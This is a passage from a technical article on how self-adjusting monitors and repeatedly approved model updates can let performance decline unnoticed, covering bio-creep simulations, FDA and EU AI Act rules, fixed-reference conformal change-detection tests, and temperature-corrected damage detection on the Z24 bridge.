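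| Predicted risk | Share treated | Average number of shocks among 200 patients | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9% (where retraining settles) | 57% | 45.7 | 0.176 |
| 31% (lowest error) | 78% | 33.5 | 0.160 |
| 40% (everyone treated) | 100% | 20.0 | 0.180 |

A model that always predicted 31% would have a lower error than the stable one, even though the actual risk would be about 17%. The higher prediction leads to more treatment, so fewer patients go into shock, and outcomes are easier to predict when shock is rare. Retraining can't find this prediction because each round treats the current records as fixed. The model with the best result for patients has the highest error of the three, so a hospital that chose its model by accuracy would reject it.

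The stable point can also be the one where the model's loss is highest. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with one parameter, θ, in which deploying the model makes every data point equal to εθ. The loss on a data point *z* is −βθ*z* + γθ²/2. Each retraining chooses the θ that minimizes loss on the data the previous version caused. With β and γ both 1 and ε at 0.8, this multiplies θ by 0.8 each round, so θ shrinks toward zero. Substituting *z* = 0.8θ shows that the loss in actual use is −0.3θ², which is highest at zero. If the model starts at θ = 1, its loss rises from −0.30 to −0.19 and then −0.12 over the first two rounds of retraining.

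Miller and colleagues propose estimating how a model changes the data and choosing a model that accounts for this effect. This requires information that ordinary retraining doesn't collect. A hospital, for example, would need to know which patients doctors treated because of an alert and how those patients would have fared otherwise. The method as usually stated minimises prediction error, so someone would also have to include patients' outcomes in the loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, classifies problems in the field by how much is known about the model's effect on the data.

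### What incident records leave out

When a monitor has learned a decline as normal, people can discover the decline only by other means, much as Dynatrace's customers found the muted alerts by investigating the damage. The number of reports is therefore almost useless for comparing systems. Suppose one company's monitors have learned ten declines as normal and another's have learned 100. If breakdowns exposed half of the first company's cases and a twentieth of the second's, each company would report five.

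The known cases are also unrepresentative, because a decline that ends in a breakdown prompts an investigation, while one that levels off at a slightly worse state may never prompt one. Hospital records of a model's accuracy may not show harm, as in the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues. Investigators also need old readings to confirm that a baseline moved. If the monitor kept only the last week of data, they may record a gradual failure as sudden.

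Routine alarm reviews are unlikely to reveal that a monitor has learned a decline as normal. Dynatrace advises that a well-set alarm on a healthy service should go off once or twice a month. A monitor that has adapted to a decline can easily meet that standard, because chance variation still triggers it occasionally. Dynatrace also tells customers to review alarms that have been silent for months, which might expose some outdated limits.

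A random check would give a better estimate than any number of incident reports. The owner of several thousand self-correcting carbon dioxide sensors could pick 60 at random and compare each with a freshly calibrated meter. If all 60 were accurate, the owner could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the sensors had learned a false zero. Operators could check server response times by comparing a random selection of quiet services with their stored readings from a year earlier. Hospitals could withhold a model's alerts from randomly chosen patients to see how well it still predicts, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this could put those patients at risk once doctors have come to rely on the alerts.

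## Approving one update after another: simulations and rules

Random checks find a decline after it has happened. A company can also try to prevent a decline by testing each new version of its software before release, but the software can still get much worse over successive versions even if every one passes.

Suppose a program reads medical scans and is right 90% of the time. The manufacturer releases an update only if it is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version in use. This is a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point. The first update scores 89%, the second 88%, and so on. After ten updates the program is right only 80% of the time, and no update has failed the test. If the manufacturer had compared each update with the original, the second would have failed.

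A manufacturer estimates accuracy from a sample, so an update passes if the data make a loss of more than one point unlikely. At the usual 5% error level, an update that is a full point worse passes about one time in twenty. But with enough test cases, an update that is half a point worse almost always passes, and twenty such updates in a row lose ten points in total. A larger sample makes this problem worse, because updates that lose less than one point become more likely to pass.

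When updates are frequent, even smaller losses per update can add up to a large decline. At Cursor's maximum pace of about 1,750 versions a year, a loss of a hundredth of a point per version would total 17.5 points over a year.

### Bio-creep in drugs and software

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A company can test a new drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If the new drug then becomes the comparison for the next one, effectiveness can fall a little with each approval.

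*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studies the same risk in medical software. It responds to a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then, the FDA had typically approved only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. Under the proposal, a company would describe its planned changes and tests in advance, and could then update the software without a new review each time. The proposal did not specify how those tests should work.

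Feng and colleagues think the risk is greater for software than for drugs, because updates are quick and easy and a developer can adjust each proposal after seeing earlier results. Some companies may also have a commercial motive for updates that don't improve the product. Drug makers have made such changes, partly because competitors find it hard to compare their own drugs with one that keeps changing.

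### Four ways to test an update

Feng and colleagues judge software on two measures, sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it doesn't flag). An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than the margin and at least one improves. This lets a manufacturer trade a small loss on one measure for a gain on the other.

Two simple policies apply this test at the 5% error level. One compares each update with the version in use, and the other compares it with the first version.

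The other two policies compare each update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. Barring mistakes in the tests, the software can't fall more than one margin below its best approved version. If the scan-reading program had improved from 90% to 95%, its accuracy could not drop below 94%. Comparing updates only with the first version would let accuracy drop to 89%, and comparing them only with the latest version would set no lower limit.

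These two policies also limit mistakes with an error budget. In the first, the expected number of bad approvals in any stretch of 15 rounds must not exceed 0.2. Testing a proposal uses up part of the budget, and the policy restores that part once the test is more than 15 rounds old. Spread evenly, the budget allows each test an error rate of only about 1.3%. Without the 15-round window, the policy would never restore the budget, and later updates would have almost no chance of approval.

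The second policy adds to the budget whenever a new version proves better than the last "benchmark" on both measures. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward ordinary approvals, because a company could earn such approvals indefinitely by switching between two equally acceptable versions.

### What the simulations found

An earlier version of the paper, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), gives the full results. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of five percentage points.

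In the first simulation, a developer proposed software that got slightly worse over 200 rounds. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching each round. Every proposal was therefore acceptable compared with the version in use, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, which ran for 100 rounds, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of worsening and ten of improving.

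| Policy | Worsening proposals: updates approved | Worsening proposals: final sensitivity | Alternating proposals: updates approved | Alternating proposals: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with version in use | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with first version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Compare with all versions, basic budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| Compare with all versions, budget with rewards | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
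| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |

Specificity followed nearly the same pattern. When the proposed updates got progressively worse, comparing them only with the version in use lowered each measure by about seven points, even without any mistakes in the tests.

Comparing each update with the first version worked badly in the second simulation, because once the software had improved well beyond the original, a much worse update could still pass. Average sensitivity over the run was 76.6%, barely higher than the 76.2% from approving everything. The policy that had failed in the first simulation did best in the second, but only the two policies that compared each update with all earlier versions did well in both.

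### The cost in good updates

Strict tests also reject improvements. In a third simulation, a developer retrained the same simple model for 40 rounds as data accumulated. Approving everything led to 38 updates, most of them sound, while the policies with error budgets approved only two or three. All the updating policies ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, because an improvement eventually came that was large enough to pass even a strict test. Until then, stricter testing kept patients on older versions, so average sensitivity over the run was 92.2% with no testing, 84.0% when comparing with the version in use and 82.5% with either error budget. The model that never changed stayed at 57.4%.

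In a fourth simulation, each proposal was four points better than the version in use on both measures. Average sensitivity was 79.0% with no testing, 77.1% when comparing with the version in use, and 75.3% or 75.7% with an error budget. (The text of the paper reports a 4% gap between two of the final models, but the table in the earlier version shows none.)

Feng and colleagues conclude that error control greatly reduces bio-creep without substantially slowing improvement. That is reasonable if the alternative is a simpler test, since error control then reduced improvement by less than two additional points. Compared with no testing, it reduced improvement by almost ten points in the third simulation. A manufacturer whose updates are nearly always good would lose a lot of improvement for protection it rarely needs, though a regulator can't know in advance which manufacturers those are.

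### When the patients change

The guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. To see what happens when this assumption fails, Feng and colleagues made the performance of every version rise and fall in cycles, while each proposal remained worse on average than the version in use.

When the performance of all versions rose and fell together, error control still worked, with about one bad approval in 50 runs. When the cycles were opposed, so that a worse version sometimes looked better, the basic budget policy approved an average of 0.8 updates per run. Sensitivity ended at 63.3% under this policy, compared with 77.3% with no updates. Part of that gap comes from where in the cycle the simulation stopped. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 68.7% under the policy and 71.2% with no updates.

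If the ranking of versions keeps changing, a mistake is hard to define, because an approval that looks bad one month may look very good the next. Feng and colleagues recommend tracking the results of all earlier proposals and checking that their ranking is stable before relying on either error budget.

All versions of a program can get worse while their ranking stays the same. In the runs where all versions moved together, sensitivity ended at 65.1%, six points below its average for the run, and the original version had fallen just as far. The policy could not detect this decline because, like the accuracy ratio that Iovine and colleagues used, it only compares versions with one another on current data. If ageing scanners had lowered the score of the scan-reading program's original version from 90% to 80%, an update that scored 82% would pass. To detect the decline, a manufacturer has to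 keep the original version's old score as well as the software itself.

Approval tests also run only when someone proposes an update, so detecting a decline between updates requires a separate statistical alarm. The study covers only software whose predictions don't change the outcome, which excludes feedback loops like the sepsis model's.

### What American rules require

Congress wrote "predetermined change control plans" into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer can change a medical device without a new application if the change follows a plan that FDA has approved. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get approval for a poor product by promising to improve it later. FDA may set performance requirements for the updates and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended.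 The statute does not itself require a comparison between each update and the original.

The rules are stricter about comparisons between products. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that FDA cleared or approved before those changes. This prevents a series of unreviewed updates from lowering the standard for the next product. However, an updated device can serve as a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a new submission, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). In reviewing that submission, FDA looks at the device's current performance but does not intend to re-review the adequacy of the earlier updates.

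The current edition of the guidance dates from August 2025. FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. According to a summary by the consultancy StarFish Medical, the assessment of effects compares the modified model with the original and covers the combined effect of all the changes. The plan also explains how the manufacturer will monitor safety and performance in real use after an update.

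This comes fairly close to a defence against bio-creep, since a series of separate tests can miss the combined effect of the changes. But the manufacturer writes the assessment before making the changes, so it is a forecast, and the guidance is not binding. How well the original standard holds depends largely on the acceptance criteria in each plan. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% in the manufacturer's evaluation. A plan for such a program would fix the standard if it made those figures the minimum for every update, but could allow bio-creep if it only required each update to be nearly as good as the last.

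Once FDA authorises a plan, its criteria have legal force. In the 2024 edition, FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order.

### What European rules require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and in many medical devices. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

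This would cover a hiring model that learns from decisions it has already influenced, but not a pump monitor that learns to treat wear as normal, because the monitor's output doesn't cause the wear. Article 15(4) also doesn't mention comparing a system with an earlier version. Article 15(1) is more useful, since it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. A regulator could treat the declared accuracy as a fixed standard, but the Act does not specify a test for each update. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, describes monitoring after sale as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn, as the AI Act Explorer shows.

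Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amending regulation. The European Commission had proposed delaying the rules until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 113 of the amended Act sets the binding dates.

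Neither the American statute nor Article 15(4) requires a manufacturer to test every update against an original standard. The American system comes closer, through the predicate rule and the criteria in individual plans.

### The case against freezing the standard

A rule that held software to its original standard forever would also cause problems. Software that is never updated becomes outdated, and FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, the page for a joint project with the University of California, San Francisco, lists new diseases such as COVID-19 as one cause. A manufacturer could update the software and keep only the standard fixed, but the standard can become outdated too.

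The original version's score may become too low a standard, as in the simulation with alternating proposals, where comparing updates with the original didn't prevent a decline from a much better version. It may also become too high, if patients become harder to diagnose and no available software could match the old score. Sometimes the old and new scores don't measure the same thing. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test from the company GRAIL for which the correct answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. Doctors can differ in how they define a case, and the test result itself may affect what they do.

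Keeping the original test data also has drawbacks. If an update uses a new measurement, such as an additional blood marker, the old records won't contain it. A developer who repeatedly tests on the same data can end up fitting the software to that data. Feng and colleagues therefore evaluate each proposal only on data collected after the developer has submitted it, which prevents such fitting but means the test population changes over time.

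They suggest a compromise in which experts thoroughly review the software every couple of years and an automatic policy approves updates in between. The experts could raise or lower the standard for a stated reason. To prevent bio-creep, they would need to compare the software with the versions and scores from all earlier reviews. If they looked back only to the previous review, the standard could sink a little each time.

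## Tests of monitors that keep a fixed reference

Experts who review software every couple of years need an alarm that works between reviews. Over a long enough period, chance alone will set off an ordinary alarm limit. For example, the latency monitor's limit of three standard deviations produced about one false alarm in two years on a server with no trend. Statisticians have developed tests that keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, and recent versions compare new data with a stored sample from a healthy period.

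### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Suppose half of a healthy server's readings are above 100 milliseconds. A gambler starts with £1 and, before each reading, bets 40% of their money that it will be above 100. A win multiplies the money by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. The bet is fair while the server is healthy, so if many people played, their average wealth would stay at £1, though most would lose nearly everything and a few would get rich.

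Suppose that everyone who reaches £20 stops playing. If more than one player in 20 reached it, the winners' money alone would come to more than £1 per player, which is impossible in a fair game. So at most 5% of players reach £20, however long they play. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses it to set the alarm threshold for monitors. If a monitor raises the alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, the lifetime probability of a false alarm is at most α.

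If latency rises by about 1 ms, roughly 70% of readings will be above 100. The same bets then typically increase the gambler's wealth by 8.6% per reading, and it passes £20 after about 36 readings. The gambler can change the size and direction of each bet, as long as they choose before seeing the reading, so software can learn how to bet as it goes without weakening the guarantee.

### How new data dilute the comparison

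This gambler has to know that 100 ms is the halfway point, but operators seldom know exactly what is normal. The standard solution is to bet on ranks, using a method called a conformal test martingale. The software reduces each input to a score, such as a classifier's uncertainty about a picture, and ranks it among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the software can offer fair bets without knowing the distribution of the scores.

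After a change, the new scores join the pool that later scores are ranked against. Suppose 100 normal scores come first and every later score is higher than all of them. The first new score outranks the whole pool, but later ones outrank the 100 old scores and only about half of the new ones. The average rank falls to 75% after 100 new scores and to 55% after 900, close to the 50% of a healthy system. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives the formula, which splits each rank into a part from the old data and a part from the new.

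*Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (2021) describes a similar effect in a stream of zeros and ones, where the share of ones jumps from 10% to 40% and the later rate gradually becomes "the new normal". But a betting test keeps the wealth it gained before the pool filled up, and one tuned to this jump still ended with about 10²⁵⁶. Dilution weakens a test most when a change comes early, before the pool holds much healthy data, or when the change is so small that evidence builds up slowly.

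### Ranking against a stored sample

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) ranks each new score against a fixed sample of healthy scores. New data can't dilute this sample or correct any quirk in it. If the sample's midpoint is slightly too low by chance, 55% of healthy scores may fall above it. A gambler who stakes 10% of their money on "above" at even odds each time would then typically turn £1 into £20 after about 600 healthy scores. Shaer and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the simple version of the test raises too many false alarms, especially when the stored sample is small.

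They solve this by charging the gambler for every bet. Let *p* be the share of stored scores below the new one, and let η be the stake, positive for a bet on high ranks and negative for a bet on low ones. Apart from a scaling constant, each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + η(*p* − ½) − |η|ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)).

*n* is the size of the stored sample, and ε limits how far its ranks can be from the true ones. The operator accepts a probability δ that the error exceeds ε. With δ at 10%, ε is 0.039 for 1,000 stored scores and 0.122 for 100. The gambler can expect to profit only if the average rank moves by more than ε. For readings that follow a bell curve, this requires a lasting change of about 0.14 standard deviations with 1,000 stored scores and 0.44 with 100.

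In simulations with 1,000 stored scores, this test detected sudden, delayed and gradual changes sooner than the standard test. On corrupted photographs, it reliably did better once the stored sample had about 500 scores.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to drop the charge. They calculated how likely each rank is for a healthy system, given the ranks so far. With *n* stored scores there are *n* + 1 possible ranks. If rank *j* has come up *N* times in the first *t* − 1 readings, its probability on the next is

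(1 + *N*)/(*n* + *t*).

A bet at these odds is fair even if the stored sample is unrepresentative. In nine simulated settings, including gradual drift, the main test needed 10% to 23% fewer readings than the test by Shaer and colleagues to reach an 80% chance of detection. The gap was much larger with small samples. With 30 stored pictures, the main test needed 23 corrupted pictures, while the test by Shaer and colleagues needed 3,757.

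The stored sample is fixed, but these odds adapt to the stream. If high ranks keep coming up, the test assigns them a higher probability. When a lasting change is present from the start, the evidence from each new reading falls to about half its initial level after *n* readings. The baseline therefore still moves to some extent, though more slowly when the stored sample is large.

Kuang and Xia also show that the test by Shaer and colleagues almost never detects a change in spread alone. If readings become 50% more variable around the same average, high and low ranks both become more common and their effects cancel out. A failing sensor could easily behave like this. A second bet, on whether ranks are far from the middle, detected such changes almost every time, and splitting the starting money between the two bets had little downside.

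A small reference sample imposes a limit that no betting scheme can remove. Kuang and Xia prove that if healthy readings follow a bell curve and their average shifts by μ standard deviations, a test with a 5% false-alarm guarantee that holds for any distribution detects the shift with probability at most

Φ(√*n* |μ| − 1.645),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the limit is 26% with 100 stored readings and 94% with 1,000. An endless stream of new readings would reveal the machine's present state perfectly, but it can't add anything to the record of its healthy state. An operator who wants to detect small losses later therefore has to collect a large sample while the machine is new.

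### Changes that come late

Most machines work properly for a long time before they deteriorate, and a gambler who always stakes 40% typically loses about 8% per reading while the server is healthy. After 4,000 healthy readings, that gambler has almost nothing left and would need about 4,300 readings after the 1 ms rise to reach £20, instead of 36.

Shaer and colleagues avoid most of this loss by not betting when the evidence is weak. But after thousands of healthy readings, their software has learned to bet very little, and it is slow to bet more when a change comes. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that the typical delay in detecting a jump of one standard deviation grew from 24 readings when no healthy readings came first to 216 after 4,000 healthy readings.

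The solution is to divide the initial £1 among an endless series of gamblers, one starting at each reading. Each keeps its share in cash until its turn, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares must add up to £1, so they shrink from 37p for the first gambler to about a 400,000th of a pound for the 4,001st. To reach £20, the 4,001st has to multiply its money about eight million times. At 8.6% growth per reading, that would take about 193 readings if the gambler knew from the start how much to stake. This is more than 36 readings but far fewer than 4,300.

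The delay grows with the logarithm of the healthy period, so each tenfold increase in that period adds roughly the same number of readings to the delay. The table shows the median delay after 4,000 healthy readings, with the size of the change given in standard deviations. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 stored readings for the jumps and 2,000 for the drifts.

| Change | Restarted bets | Shaer and colleagues | Standard test |
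|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 1 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Jump of 2 | 30 | 122 | 141 |
| Drift of 0.015 per reading | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| Drift of 0.03 per reading | 60 | 142 | 161 |
| Drift of 0.05 per reading | 47 | 126 | 146 |

On corrupted photographs, with 1,000 stored scores and 8,000 clean pictures before the change, the restarted test needed 51 pictures to detect the change, while the test by Shaer and colleagues needed 245. Across the experiments, the restarted test was about two to five times faster when the change followed 4,000 to 8,000 healthy readings. On simulated data, it had little or no advantage when the change came immediately. Both fixed-reference tests raised a false alarm in at most 1% of healthy simulated streams, whatever the size of the stored sample.

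Liu and colleagues prove that some logarithmic growth in detection delay is unavoidable for any test that limits the lifetime probability of a false alarm, because the test has to spread a 5% allowance over an unlimited future. Feng and colleagues faced a similar problem with their error budget for software updates, so they restored it after 15 rounds. Older methods limit only the average frequency of false alarms, and their worst-case delay doesn't depend on how long the system has been running. For a pump that should last 20 years, an occasional false alarm may be acceptable in exchange for a faster response.

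Computing power also limits the restarted test. Its faster implementation can handle about 20,000 readings on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. That covers more than 50 years of daily readings but less than six hours of readings taken every second.

### What happens under slow drift

The theorem about delay assumes that the data change once and then stay the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly cover gradual change, so the evidence on drift comes from simulations like those in the table.

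The earlier latency trend of 0.05 ms a day, with random variation of 2 ms, is a drift of 0.025 standard deviations per reading. This is between the two slowest drifts in the table, so the restarted test should detect it in two to three months, whereas the running average could follow it indefinitely. However, the simulations used 2,000 stored readings, or five and a half years of daily data, and detection would take longer with a shorter record.

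It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from the fixed reference. When the slowest drift began immediately, the restarted test took 65 readings, the one by Shaer and colleagues 64 and the standard test 67. Under a steady drift, each new reading tends to be higher than all earlier ones, so it still ranks high in a pool that already contains drifted readings. The standard test also never discards its healthy data, unlike a monitor that relearns from last week's readings. In these simulations, the new way of betting contributed much more than the switch to a fixed sample. A fixed sample should matter more when a decline levels off, because new readings would then gradually become typical of a growing pool.

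Even the slowest drift in the table is quick, moving the readings by one standard deviation in 67 steps. For slower drifts, a simple calculation suggests that, with 2,000 stored readings, the penalty for betting outweighs the evidence until the readings have moved by about 0.1 standard deviations. After that, each further reading adds evidence on average, so a drift that continues should eventually trigger the alarm at any speed. A drift that stops before reaching that level may never trigger it.

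All this assumes that healthy readings are independent, and many aren't. *The Premise Is the Problem* shows that the guarantee can fail badly in a standard test. Its forecasting models predicted 96 steps ahead at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 observations they were scored against. In a simulation without any change, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee.

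A fixed reference would not solve this problem. Vibration readings taken a second apart reflect the same load on the pump, and server readings follow the daily pattern of traffic. An operator could use one reading a day, always from the same hour, but this would discard most of the data and delay the detection of sudden faults. These drawbacks are often acceptable when the decline takes a year.

### From "changed" to "harmful"

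These tests detect change, so all of them would raise an alarm if the company moved its server to a more distant building. The operator would still have to decide whether the change mattered. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) instead tests whether a model's error has risen by more than a stated tolerance.

The monitor needs the correct answers for at least some cases, which can arrive late or in batches. It uses labelled examples from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the model's original error. It also calculates a lower limit on the model's average error since deployment, which it updates as answers come in and which remains valid however often the operator checks it. The alarm goes off when this lower limit exceeds the upper limit on the original error by more than the tolerance. If the original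 error was 10% and the tolerance is five points, the monitor should stay silent while the true average is at or below 15%, apart from a small chance of a false alarm. New inputs can drift in any way, provided the cases are independent.

This rule allows input changes that don't affect accuracy. It also resists gradual loss of accuracy that can pass a series of approval tests, because the tolerance applies to the total loss since deployment rather than to each month's loss. That protection lasts only if the developer keeps the original error as the reference after retraining the model.

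A second weakness is the use of an average since deployment. Suppose the model has made 10% errors for 9,000 steps and its error rate suddenly jumps to 30%. After *k* more steps the average is

(900 + 0.3*k*)/(9,000 + *k*),

which reaches 15% only when *k* is 3,000. The monitor must therefore wait for 3,000 steps of tripled errors before the quantity it tests even passes the limit, and then a little longer to be statistically sure.

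The average also lags when performance declines slowly. If, again after 9,000 good steps, the error rate rises from 10% by one percentage point every 1,000 steps, the average takes about 15,700 more steps to reach 15%, and by then the model is wrong almost 26% of the time. Although the reference is fixed, the measure of current performance still includes all the earlier good results.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any test does. A test that began at step 9,001 would cover only data with the 30% error rate. Running so many tests without dividing the false-alarm allowance among them weakens the lifetime guarantee, so an operator would judge the procedure by its average time to a false alarm. The shrinking shares that Liu and colleagues use might preserve the lifetime guarantee here too, though their experiments monitor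 changes in scores rather than error rates.

### Estimating harm without the answers

Schirmer and colleagues extend this approach to models that adapt to unlabelled inputs. They replace the unavailable errors with a count of uncertain predictions.

The monitor keeps 1,000 labelled examples from the original data. It uses them to find the confidence threshold that best separates the model's wrong answers from its right ones, then measures the share of all answers that are right but fall below the threshold. If that share is 4%, and 25% of the model's answers to new inputs later fall below the threshold, the monitor estimates that at least about 21% of the new answers are wrong, before allowing for sampling error.

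This inference holds only if, as described earlier, cases where the model is unsure but right don't become more common unless confident mistakes increase by at least as much. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable without labels, as the two explanations for the pump readings showed. Adapting a model, as Tent does, also changes its confidence, so after every update the monitor runs the new model on the same 1,000 labelled examples and uses the results to set a new threshold.

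Schirmer and colleagues allowed a five-point rise in error and a 20% lifetime probability of a false alarm. With severe image noise, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It raised no alarm on clean images, or on satellite images from later years, where the error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance. When noise grew gradually, the alarm came only slightly later than that of a monitor with access to the correct answers.

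Schirmer and colleagues also made Tent adapt so aggressively that it collapsed, giving the same answer to every picture, and the monitor raised an alarm soon after. This is encouraging, since a collapsing model's own confidence might have been useless as evidence. Recalibrating on labelled examples probably helped, because a model that always gives the same answer gets most of those examples wrong.

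For methods that adapt only a model's final layer, the uncertainty measure missed severe noise, and the researchers had to use a different measure based on how far an input lies from the typical example of each class. The condition also failed throughout one test of a model that didn't adapt. An operator can check the condition only with labelled new data, which this monitor is meant to do without. Because the monitor averages over the whole period since deployment, it has the same difficulty with late changes. The severe noise was present from the first step, which is the easiest case for such an average.

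### Monitors that decide when to adapt

The monitor in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to mild covariate shift by weighting the scores it compares, so that a moderate change in the inputs doesn't count as evidence against the model. It raises an alarm for concept shift, or for inputs too different from the old data for reweighting to help, and shows the operator which of the two has occurred. The researchers report better results than the leading alternatives on real data.

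This division is sensible for keeping predictions accurate, but it can be misleading about the condition of a machine. In the earlier example with 1,000 pumps, worn bearings produced more middle and high readings, but those readings still meant a faulty pump. That is a covariate shift within the range of the old data, so a monitor built on this principle should adapt to it, even though the number of faulty pumps has more than tripled. After the harmless change of mountings, middle readings no longer indicated a fault. That is a concept shift, so it should trigger the alarm. To catch the wear, the company would also have to monitor the number of faults.

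Protected test-time adaptation, which Bar, Shaer and Romano introduced in 2024, uses the betting itself to guide the updates. The bets concern the entropy of the model's predictions, and the model adapts in response to evidence that this entropy has changed. This should discourage updates when the data haven't shifted. But as Schirmer and colleagues point out, a change in entropy doesn't necessarily mean that performance has fallen. The monitor also loses its evidence if adaptation brings the entropy back to its old level, even if the model hasn't regained its accuracy.

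*The Premise Is the Problem* tested using one signal both to update a model and to monitor it. The adapting forecasters' errors soon stopped showing a lasting change, while the errors of the original model, frozen and run on the same data, stayed high. When feedback arrived as late as it would in real use, the adapting forecasters also did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons.

The study's automatic responses to alarms brought further risks, since some acted too often on clean data and some made the forecasts diverge. The reset schemes for image classifiers could tolerate false alarms, but not every system can.

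A frozen copy is a simple safeguard, since the operator can run it beside the adapting model and compare their errors whenever correct answers are available. But the frozen copy's errors would also stay high after a harmless change, such as new cooling fans on a motor. The operator would then have to decide whether to replace the frozen copy, and the data from the two models isn't enough to decide that.

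## Tests of outside information for telling legitimate change from deterioration

An operator deciding whether to replace a frozen model needs information that the data stream lacks, such as the weather, a maintenance log or a fresh set of correct answers. Researchers have tested several ways to supply it, each of which depends on a condition that someone has to check.

### Temperature and the Z24 bridge

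The Z24 was a concrete road bridge over a Swiss motorway. Researchers monitored it for almost a year before its demolition in 1998, and near the end they damaged it on purpose. Among other things, they lowered a pier by up to 95 millimetres, chipped away concrete and broke 6 of 16 tendons.

Almost every hour, software calculated the bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it tends to vibrate. Damage usually lowers these by making a structure less stiff, but cold weather raised them by stiffening the asphalt on the deck. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the effect of temperature at about 30% and that of damage at about 7%. An alarm limit wide enough to allow for a Swiss winter would therefore miss the damage, and a baseline that adapted to the seasons could also adapt to the damage.

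In the original analysis, Peeters and De Roeck (2001) modelled each frequency as a function of temperature, using readings from the healthy bridge. A new reading far from the model's prediction probably had a cause other than temperature, such as damage. Soo Lon Wah, Chen and Owen tested this approach on the same bridge in *A regression-based damage detection method for structures*. They fitted curves to 3,000 readings from before the damage and raised an alarm when the prediction error was more than three standard deviations from its usual average.

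They also tested a version that needs no thermometer. Suppose two frequencies both depend on the temperature *T*, so that

*f*₁ = *a* + α*T* and *f*₂ = *b* + β*T*.

Solving the first equation for *T* and substituting it into the second gives

*f*₂ = *b* + (β/α)(*f*₁ − *a*).

One frequency now predicts the other in any weather. Damage tends to break this relation because it affects some frequencies more than others. On the Z24 bridge, damage mainly affected the second frequency.

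| Method | Undamaged readings passed | Damaged readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from temperature | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Predict from another frequency | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Predict from temperature, alarm after three outliers in a row | 100% | 74.7% |
| Predict from another frequency, alarm after three outliers in a row | 100% | 92.9% |

Cointegration, a method from economics, extends this idea to several signals at once by searching for a weighted combination that stays steady even though each signal wanders. If cooling by 10 degrees raises one frequency by 0.1 hertz and another by 0.2, the second frequency minus twice the first stays the same as the temperature changes. If damage then lowers the second frequency alone by 0.1 hertz, the combination also falls by 0.1 hertz.

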